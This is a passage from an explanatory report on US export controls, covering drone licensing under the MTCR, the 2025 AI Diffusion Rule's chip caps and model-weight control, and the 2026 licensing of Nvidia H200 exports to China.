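Even with a softer default, a government may refuse an export for other reasons. According to Kuramitsu, as of September 2025 the United States had not been selling or giving large drones to Ukraine because it feared Russia would capture the technology. That concern is unrelated to the MTCR and would apply equally to a fighter jet.

### Commerce's rules of 2026

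BIS eased its controls on civilian drones twice in 2026, but neither change covered Category I drones, which can carry 500 kg for 300 km. In January it removed the license requirement for exporting commercial drones with less than an hour's endurance to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to the Federal Register (2026). It also made certain longer-range cargo and crop-spraying drones eligible for a license exception, which lets companies ship to close US partners without an individual license if they meet notification and reporting conditions. The exception had never before been open to any item controlled for missile reasons. BIS expected 30 fewer license applications a year as a result of the changes.

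The second rule, BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), took effect on August 13. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, drones that fly for less than three hours and have a range under 300 km can now go to most destinations without a license, unless they contain certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment. BIS kept that exception to prevent people from buying a cheap drone to remove an expensive sensor. Missile controls still apply to any drone with a range of 300 km or more.

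The old threshold therefore remains in the Commerce Department's regulations. BIS lets companies export some smaller drones without applying for a license, but it still reviews applications for civilian Category I drones case by case under the 2021 rule.

### Do refusals only help other suppliers?

Ford worried about losing sales to competitors, but he also feared that partners who refused to sell slow drones were leaving the market to the least responsible suppliers, who were "free to sell whatever they wish to whomever they wish". By this reasoning, an American sale with conditions is better for nonproliferation than a Chinese sale without them.

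There is evidence for the first half of this. In *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, published by The Washington Institute, former Pentagon officials Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley write that many Middle Eastern governments turned to suppliers such as China after repeated US refusals. They list Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq as buyers of Chinese drones, and say some governments in the region have worked with China on manufacturing. They don't break down the sales by drone size, so some of the drones may have been below the Category I threshold. Press and expert reports collected by the Congressional Research Service do name China and the UAE as exporters of Category I drones, though a UAE official denied in 2018 that the country made or exported any.

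But several of the competitors that American officials complain about belong to the MTCR or follow its Guidelines. Turkey is a partner and has accepted the same presumption of denial as the United States. Its arms exports have tripled to $10 billion, driven by drone sales, and it supplies nearly 40 countries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Turkish defense exports triple to $10 billion fueled by drone sales*. Israel follows the Guidelines without being a partner. In September 2025, a US official said the new policy would stop the United States from "ceding that space to Turkey and China". Ford's nonproliferation argument does not apply to competition with Turkey, since a sale that moves from a Turkish company to an American one stays within the regime.

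Some lost sales also had little to do with the presumption. Karako blames MTCR restrictions for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones instead of American ones when Russia invaded in February 2022. But Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2 carries about 150 kg, far below the Category I threshold, and the United States had exempted slow drones from the presumption a year and a half earlier.

Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, predicted in 2020 that the change would win the United States few new customers, because buyers were turning to smaller drones that the Category I presumption never covered. Later trade figures are consistent with her prediction. *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in which the United States and Iran account for 86 percent of military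 drone exports. The data cover drones of every size, so they reflect wartime demand more than competition over Reapers.

China also restricts some drone exports. On August 5, 2026, its Commerce Ministry ordered "case-by-case strict review" for drones, key components and related technology going to the United States, according to Anadolu Agency's *China to tighten export controls on drone-related dual-use items to US* (2026). The ministry cited national security and nonproliferation, but it announced the measure alongside sanctions on American organizations and demanded that Washington withdraw its own restrictions, so the measure was at least partly retaliation. China used the phrase "case-by-case" to tighten a control, whereas BIS had used it in 2021 to relax one.

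A broader set of changes followed on October 19 and took effect on November 18. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, describes two tiers:

- Drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for three hours or more need authorization.
- Drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours, and can handle strong gusts, go through a simpler procedure in which the exporter files information and obtains a certificate before each shipment.

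China also controls exports of engines above certain power levels and autopilots designed for drones. The controls cover parts that Russia uses to build and operate its Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones, and Ukraine welcomed the restrictions, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). They could matter a good deal because China dominates the industry. One Chinese company, DJI, has held more than two-thirds of the global drone market in recent years, according to AFP's *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones* (2026).

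BIS had adopted the same three-hour threshold two months earlier. China is not an MTCR partner, but it and the United States now apply similar criteria to smaller civilian drones.

This only somewhat weakens Ford's claim that outsiders sell without restraint. China announced license requirements, not a presumption of denial, and promised to approve applications that meet its conditions, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Because the measures concern dual-use goods, they also provide little evidence of how China handles sales of the large armed drones that compete with the Reaper, the sales on which the competition argument depends.

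### The reaction and the precedent

Critics of the 2020 policy worried mainly about its effect on other governments and on people living under the governments that bought the drones. Stohl told Reuters that the policy would allow other countries "to ignore international restraints" and put economic gain ahead of security and human rights. Senator Bob Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, said it made exports to human rights abusers more likely. Kimball noted that two likely beneficiaries, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, had carried out air strikes on civilian targets in Yemen. The MTCR's factors deal with weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, so they would have done little to address that concern, and the presumption of denial had restrained such sales only as a side effect.

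The White House defended the 2020 change by arguing that the old rule left allies with "subpar technology" and so weakened deterrence. R. Clarke Cooper, the State Department official responsible for arms sales, pointed to the spread of Chinese drones and to growing demand from both armies and businesses. Dent and Rumley welcomed the 2025 change as long overdue, but wrote that competing with China for drone sales "is not, in itself, a strategy". They thought American officials had good reason to fear that adversaries would get hold of the technology, and they asked for strict terms with buyers and a robust way to oversee them.

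In February 2018, before the United States made its formal proposal, Vann Van Diepen warned that if partners relaxed the rules for drones because armies now used them in ordinary wars, the same reasoning would later justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. This has partly happened within the United States. The January 2025 memorandum opened some Category I missiles to more flexible review, and the State Department described its September 2025 drone policy as a complement to it. Karako would go further and replace the presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval for close allies, for missiles as well as drones. He and Van Diepen largely agree that the drone exception leads to looser rules for missiles, but they disagree about whether the United States should want that.

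## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

In January 2025, the same month President Biden loosened US policy on missile exports to selected partner countries, his administration set licensing defaults for artificial intelligence. BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13 and published it two days later, shortly before Biden left office. The rule covered the powerful chips that companies use to train and run AI models. It also covered model weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with a model's architecture, make up a working AI system.

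The United States already required licenses to send these chips to China and a number of other countries. The new rule extended the requirement worldwide and made the default decision on an application depend mostly on the buyer's country.

### Three groups of countries

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading data center chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the strictest controls began at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that had enough performance per unit of area.

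The regulatory text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lists an allied group of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. An embargoed group contained Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Brazil, formed a middle group.

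| Group | Chips allowed | Default for chip applications | Default for controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | No country cap | Approval presumed, and many buyers needed no application | No license needed if the weights were stored securely |
| Middle | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | Approval presumed up to the cap, then a "policy of denial" | Denial presumed |
| Embargoed | No allocation | Denial presumed | Denial presumed |

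None of the three groups got the neutral case-by-case review that most Category II items get under the MTCR's Guidelines. For these chips, officials would start with a presumption of either approval or denial for every destination, and the review provisions did not specify what would overcome either presumption.

The license review policy depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. A Chinese company's data center in Germany faced a presumption of denial. A Dutch company ordering chips for a site in Brazil had a presumption of approval, and the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same interpretation. The rule's text is unclear about whether the Dutch company would have kept that presumption once Brazil reached its cap.

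BIS used "presumption of denial" for the embargoed group and "policy of denial" for a middle-group country that had used up its allocation. ArentFox Schiff treats the two as the same. Read literally, though, a policy of denial leaves less room for exceptions, so once Poland's allocation ran out, a Polish company could have started from a worse position than a Chinese one. BIS very likely did not intend this.

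### A chip order before and after the cap

Suppose a Polish cloud company without any special status wants 20,000 chips with a TPP of 15,800 each, or 316 million TPP in total. If BIS has already licensed 400 million for Poland since the start of 2025, the order would bring the total to 716 million. That is below the cap of 790 million, which Perkins Coie equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The exporter attaches the purchase order to its application, and BIS reviews the application under a presumption of approval. The resulting license is generally valid for one year.

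The company later orders another 10,000 chips, or 158 million TPP. That would bring Poland's total to 874 million, 84 million over the cap. BIS could perhaps have licensed the roughly 4,700 chips that still fit under the cap, but the rule did not say how to treat an order that would take a country over it. Once Poland had reached its cap, officials would have reviewed every further application under the policy of denial.

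The company would still have had several ways to get computing power:

- Poland's government could give the United States assurances, in return for which BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP. The second order would then fit, and the presumption of approval would return. BIS had listed no country as having given such assurances when it published the rule.
- The company could apply to become a "national validated end user", a buyer that BIS had vetted in advance for one country. It would then have its own allocation, which in the first quarter of 2026 was 1.899 billion TPP, or about 120,000 chips.
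- It could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 chips, under an exception for small orders that needed no license.
- It could rent computing power from an American or other allied company that had chips in Poland.

According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips that went to validated end users did not count against the country's cap. By 2027 a single national validated end user could have held 5.064 billion TPP in one country, more than six times the standard country cap. The cap therefore limited unvetted buyers much more than it limited Poland as a whole.

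In return, vetted companies had to meet US government standards for physical and computer security, avoid ties to the militaries of embargoed countries, and report their chip inventories twice a year. An applicant for national status also had to explain how it would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

Companies from the allied group could qualify for a "universal" status that let them build in many countries. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

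### The control on model weights

BIS added an entry to its control list, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations (calculations). The entry did not cover published weights, so a developer could post a model of any size for anyone to download without a license.

Published models also affected which closed models were controlled. A closed model was exempt if it had been trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. For example, if the best published model performed as well as a closed model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would fall outside 4E091, even though it exceeded the original threshold. There would be little point in refusing to export it when foreign buyers could download a better model.

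This adjustment would have been harder to apply than a fixed number. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so "the number needed" depends on whose methods are used and when. The rule would have judged capability from an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which can rank models differently. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model was exempt, but they could also classify their own models.

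For weights above the threshold, BIS required a license for every destination and presumed denial for any user headquartered outside the allied group. An exception let users headquartered inside the group receive weights without a license, even at a site in the middle group, if the site met the security standards. An American company could therefore have stored its model in a secure data center in India, but an Indian company asking for a copy would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese company.

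The middle group thus had a quota for chips but none for weights. The regulatory text does not explain the difference, but a quota would make little sense for something its holder can copy without limit. Weights resemble the missile factories that the MTCR bans partners from exporting, because one transfer can supply any number of later users.

The control also applied to models made abroad. If a French developer trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to US controls, the weights came under US export rules, and sending them to an Indian company would have required a US license. The rule did not restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet, in which the customer receives answers but not the weights.

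### How the rule differed from the MTCR

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a chip's technical performance mainly determined whether the rule applied, while the licensing presumption depended on the destination. Exports of the same chip faced a presumption of approval for Japan and of denial for China, while the presumption for Poland depended on how many chips Poland already had. Under the MTCR, a Category I rocket faces a strong presumption of denial whether the buyer is Japan or Pakistan.

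The rule split the MTCR's own members among its three groups. Of the 35 partners, 18 were in the allied group, counting the United States, 16 were in the middle group, and Russia was in the embargoed group.

The rule also differed from the MTCR in keeping a running total. A rocket that crosses both Category I thresholds is dangerous by itself, whereas the danger from a chip depends largely on how many others its owner can connect to it. A threshold for single items would not distinguish a university that buys 100 chips from a company that buys 50,000.

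Because of these choices, governments would more likely have disagreed about who owned a buyer, where the chips were, and which countries deserved to be in the allied group, whereas in the Black Shaheen dispute they disagreed about how far a missile could fly. The regulation named the allied group's members but set no criteria for joining it.

### Why the Biden administration used tiers

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule on security grounds, citing US intelligence assessments that advanced models could aid military applications and cyberattacks, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, and support mass surveillance. BIS also expected large benefits in areas such as health care and education if trustworthy organizations used the models under secure conditions. A ban on sales outside the allied group would have prevented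 many of those benefits, while unrestricted sales would have done little to reduce the risks.

The rule also had an economic motive. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore" the technology and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described an aim to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

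*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a CSIS paper, explains why officials might have worried about the middle group in particular. Companies tend to build data centers where electricity is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer financial incentives. Some of these countries may not share US priorities, and the United States cannot easily shield them from Chinese influence. The caps and the vetting program gave Washington something to offer these countries and their companies in exchange for better security.

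### Objections from industry and allies

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule drew protests from industry and from US partners and allies. According to the law firm O'Melveny, when the Trump administration abandoned the rule, BIS cited industry concerns that it suppressed innovation and blocked access to foreign markets. BIS also said the rule was hurting US diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

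The country list makes the diplomatic complaint easy to understand. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the allied group. Companies in Poland, Portugal and the Czech Republic, all NATO members, faced caps that German and Spanish companies did not. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that every middle-group country had an identical allocation. India, with more than a billion people, had the same 790 million TPP as Luxembourg.

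Jenner & Block reports that the Commerce Department also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". This criticism has merit. A data center company had to know its country group, its parent company's country group, the running total for its host country and which exceptions it could use. If it wanted vetted status, it also had to follow an allocation that changed almost every quarter. Much of this complexity came from provisions meant to make the rule less restrictive, such as the small-order exception and the separate allocations for vetted buyers, so a simpler rule with the same caps would have blocked more sales.

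The claim about innovation is harder to judge. Caps might have cost American chipmakers revenue they would have spent on research, but the caps might also have left more chips for American AI developers at a time of high demand. The net effect would have depended on how many middle-group countries reached their caps and how many buyers obtained vetted status.

### From non-enforcement to removal

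BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for some security standards. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would replace it.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued a year after the announcement, found that the rule was still in effect even though Commerce was acting as if it had been repealed. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step in a longer process. GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not final, but concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was final and was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

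Commerce tried once to issue a new regulation early in 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule for White House review on February 26 and withdrew it in mid-March. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licenses to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. That requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule did not affect it.

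The classification for model weights, 4E091, also went unused. When Commerce restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied instead on an is-informed letter to the company, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

BIS repealed most of the rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The interim rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the country caps and 4E091, and added new controls on remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept both an exception for companies that manufacture or store advanced chips and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

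BIS stated in the November rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", so no official applied the policy of denial to a country that had reached its cap, and no developer had to seek a license for its model weights under 4E091. Some companies may still have changed their plans during the four months before the May 2025 announcement. In January, the law firm Gibson Dunn had advised clients to start preparing because it expected the concerns behind the rule to continue under Trump (*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025).

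## Nvidia H200 exports to China in 2026

While the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced, US officials continued to apply an older presumption of denial to license applications for advanced AI chips going to China. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a data center chip, and similar products. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the regulations, effective January 15. Exporters still need a license for these chips, but officials now review an application case by case if the chip is below two performance limits and the exporter certifies that a list of conditions is met.

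In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the agency, argued that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He did not explain how, but presumably the sales would earn money for American companies and keep Chinese developers using American hardware.

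### Two limits on performance

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's processor and its memory. It matters most when a chip runs a trained model, because the chip may have to read all the model's weights again for each word the model produces. If the weights take up 70 GB, a chip with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s can read them at most 69 times a second, however fast its processor is.

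According to Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 has the same processing speed as the older H100, and so the same TPP of about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 36,000.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Default for a certified export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the January rule | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 GB/s | |
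| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s | Denial presumed |

Chipmakers often advertise speeds about twice as high by assuming that the chip can skip some of the calculations. US rules don't count that gain. If they did, the H200 would have a TPP of nearly 32,000 and would fail the test.

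The MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, comes within half a percent of the TPP limit. BIS names it as an example of a qualifying chip, and probably set the limit at 21,000 to include it.

A missile belongs in the MTCR's Category I only if it reaches both the 500 kg payload and 300 km range thresholds, so a seller can avoid the presumption of denial by reducing either figure. But the presumption applies to a chip that reaches either of its two limits, so the chip's maker must keep both figures down to avoid it.

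A chipmaker could still design a chip to fit under both limits. Half a B200, for example, would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s. BIS's summary of the rule would exclude such a chip because it restricts case-by-case review to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule came out, but the regulation itself does not contain that restriction. The regulation does limit sales to China to a share of US sales, so a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

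### What exporters must certify

The exporter has to certify or document all of the following:

- Sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be no more than 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
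- The chips are not for military or intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and no party on certain US restricted lists is involved.
- The buyer has physical security and procedures for screening its own customers.
- The buyer will not give barred parties remote access to the chips. The exporter must also list any remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
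- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before it leaves.

The supply condition covers new and existing orders for every advanced chip the exporter makes. Read literally, it would give an American company's order for B200s priority over a Chinese company's order for H200s. That could be a serious obstacle for a supplier with a long waiting list, although BIS allows for normal delivery times.

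The 50 percent cap counts shipments since the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China, and that limit would rise with further US sales. Each product has its own cap, so the rule limits exports of any one chip relative to its US sales. Unlike the country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule, it does not limit the total computing power China can buy.

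The license conditions also cover model weights. If the buyer rents out its chips, neither the buyer nor its cloud customers may transfer weights trained on those chips to anyone the exporter did not name in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS thus used a chip license to restrict some models that Chinese companies train themselves, while its separate control on weights went unused.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, and it checks that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated. Testing can catch a mislabeled chip, but it can't stop a buyer from passing a correctly labeled one to the Chinese military. BIS depends mostly on reports from the exporter and the buyer to guard against that. The agency promises to confirm certifications "routinely", though it seldom visits foreign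 buyers before shipment.

If an exporter does not certify that it meets the conditions, or commit to certifying this before shipment, officials review its application under the presumption of denial. An exporter that meets every condition gets a neutral review but can still be refused. The rule does not specify what would justify refusing a fully certified application, so companies that qualify for neutral review still do not know what they must do to get a license.

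### Sales that still face a presumption of denial

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial for:

- chips that reach either performance limit;
- exports to other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran;
- shipments to China from a third country, and transfers from one company to another inside China;
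- exports to sites outside China that belong to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, can get case-by-case review for H200s going to a data center in Hangzhou, but it faces a presumption of denial for the same chips going to one in Malaysia. BIS did not explain this difference, which gives Chinese companies a reason to keep their American chips in China, where US officials would probably find it harder to check on them.

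In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters about the license requirement for overseas sites, which dates from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement to another part of the regulations, and companies asked whether it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing that rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

### How many chips BIS approved

BIS predicted that the January rule would bring in 100 more license applications a year, which can cover a great many chips. It reasoned that companies are "more likely to submit licenses" under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. Missile-related applications had similarly doubled after Commerce softened its policy on some Indian and Pakistani buyers.

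The best evidence of what followed is a set of normally confidential license records. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published them on November 19, 2026, using a power under the Export Control Reform Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives rounded totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved. The exact figures are 3,444,160 and 879,868, according to 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*, a report from the South Korean outlet iNews24. BIS therefore approved 25.5 percent of the chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell.

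That percentage is based on chips, so it is not comparable with Commerce's approval rates for missile technology, which are based on applications. BIS also did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million chips, since some requests may still have been under review.

The records run from December 2025 to May 2026, starting before the rule took effect on January 15. The totals do not separate decisions under the new policy from any that officials made between Trump's announcement and the rule. They also exclude decisions made after May 11, the date on the tables, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

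Press reports identify the buyers of 572,000 of the approved chips. The table groups subsidiaries with their parent companies and adds the date the Pentagon put each company on its list of alleged Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Joined the Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | January 2025 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | Not listed |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None reported | June 2026 |
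| DiDi | None reported | 75,000 | Not listed |
| Kuaishou | None reported | 75,000 | Not listed |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None reported | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | None reported | June 2026 |

Seven of the nine approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that officials limited each buyer to that number from each supplier. The January rule contains no such limit. If officials did apply one, Tencent and ByteDance doubled their totals by buying from both suppliers, with the AMD chips going to subsidiaries.

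The 879,868 H200s would total about 13.9 billion TPP, the same as roughly 386,000 B200s. The per-chip limit therefore did not stop BIS from approving a very large amount of computing power. A company would need more electricity and networking equipment to do the same work with the slower chips, so the limit still raises China's costs.

To ship all of the approved chips under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia and AMD would need to have supplied about 1.76 million of the same products to US customers.

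Few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. The tables list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Officials reported no sales in February and a "trivial" quantity in July. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. EconoTimes notes that the records do not rule out later shipments under amended licenses or through other countries. On the available evidence, though, the new default has so far had little direct effect on China's supply of computing power.

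### Objections to the approvals

Critics in both parties objected most to the buyers. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, about 31 percent. 정 reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, called that share surprising and doubted that Commerce had done a proper national security review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Commerce had held up other license applications for long periods while apparently approving advanced chips for China with little scrutiny. He asked for a public hearing with Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

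The 31 percent figure uses the Pentagon's list as it stood in November 2026. Only Tencent was on the list when BIS made its decisions, and its 150,000 chips are about 17 percent of the total. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) also notes that some buyers were added to the list after BIS had cleared their licenses. Still, the Pentagon listed three more of the buyers within weeks of the period the records cover. It had presumably been gathering evidence about them for some time, and BIS normally consults the Pentagon, among other agencies, on applications.

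Being on the Pentagon's list does not bar a company from getting a Commerce license. Commerce keeps a separate list of restricted companies, and the January rule relies on Commerce's definition of a military end user. The US government can therefore call Tencent a Chinese military company while accepting an exporter's statement that chips for Tencent are not going to a military user. The designation and the statement could both be correct if the definitions differ enough, but officials have not publicly explained how they reached that conclusion about Tencent.

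The committee also accused Nvidia of planning to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, two companies suspected of smuggling chips, as candidates to install data center equipment. Nvidia had judged the risk of diversion through them to be low. If the suspicions are right, Nvidia's assessment is a more direct problem for the January rule than the Pentagon's list, because the rule relies heavily on exporters to vet the other parties to a sale.

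Commerce replied that it had reviewed each application individually under the security requirements it adopted in January. Nvidia said it had approval only for limited quantities and under strict conditions. The January rule supports Commerce on the procedure, since case-by-case review leaves officials free to approve a sale to a controversial buyer. But neither Commerce nor Nvidia answered the critics' questions about what officials had learned about these buyers and why they thought the risk was acceptable. A presumption of denial would have required officials to find a strong reason for each approval, even if they never published it.

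### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

The presumption of denial for Chinese companies' overseas sites covered chips that those companies bought but not chips they rented. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that selling remote computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not get a license for chips in Malaysia could therefore rent the same chips from a data center there.

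BIS narrowed this gap on November 19, 2026, in the same interim final rule that repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency took the unusual step of crediting the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That limit equals about 760 H200s. A Chinese university department renting a few dozen chips would stay well below it on its own, while a company training a large model would probably exceed it.

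According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together the capacity of data centers that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large Chinese contract among linked sites. The control also applies if a data center buys chips for other customers and later uses them to serve Chinese ones. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license to continue. Computing that runs only commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app, is exempt if the companies involved meet reporting requirements.

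A separate provision requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick had decided these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Johnson also cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Chinese company, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

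*U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, but mentions no default for the data center licenses. If officials presume denial, a data center in Johor will in effect have to choose between its large Chinese customers and its next delivery of American chips. Under case-by-case review, it might keep both by accepting conditions on who uses the chips and for what.

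Governments in the region responded cautiously. Singapore said it was discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to give legitimate businesses access to advanced chips. Malaysia pointed out that it had required permits since July 2025 for exporting or transshipping powerful US AI chips. Greg Poling of CSIS told the broadcaster CNA that balancing American and Chinese technology would become "progressively harder" for companies in the region.

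Under the November rule, a chip seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" of a data center's Chinese customers, so BIS requires companies to investigate who owns and controls those customers. Until someone traces the ownership, a developer in China could still hide behind a subsidiary or reseller, just as buyers of missile parts have hidden behind front companies.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

BIS changed the default for the H200 without a vote in Congress and could change it again the same way. To restrict that freedom, Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before selling AI chips to adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that it covered chips at least as capable as the H20, a weaker Nvidia product,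 and followed the procedure Congress uses for arms sales.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would also have written security conditions from the new H200 rule into law, according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*. Mast therefore accepted some of BIS's safeguards but objected to the sales, arguing that Nvidia was asking to sell chips "which are the cutting edge of warfare" to companies that work for the Chinese military.

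In June, Mast (2026) offered a detailed version of this approach, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would divide chips for China and several other countries into two groups with different rules.

BIS could still license exports of chips such as the H200, but it would first have to send Congress the application, the proposed license and a set of certifications. Officials would have to certify, for example, that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. That would be difficult to certify for Tencent. Congress would then have at least 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution.

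Congress's power to block sales is limited, because a president can veto a joint resolution and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A president who wanted a sale to go ahead could therefore usually get it. The certifications might restrain officials more, because officials would have to put their reasons in writing and answer for any that turned out to be wrong.

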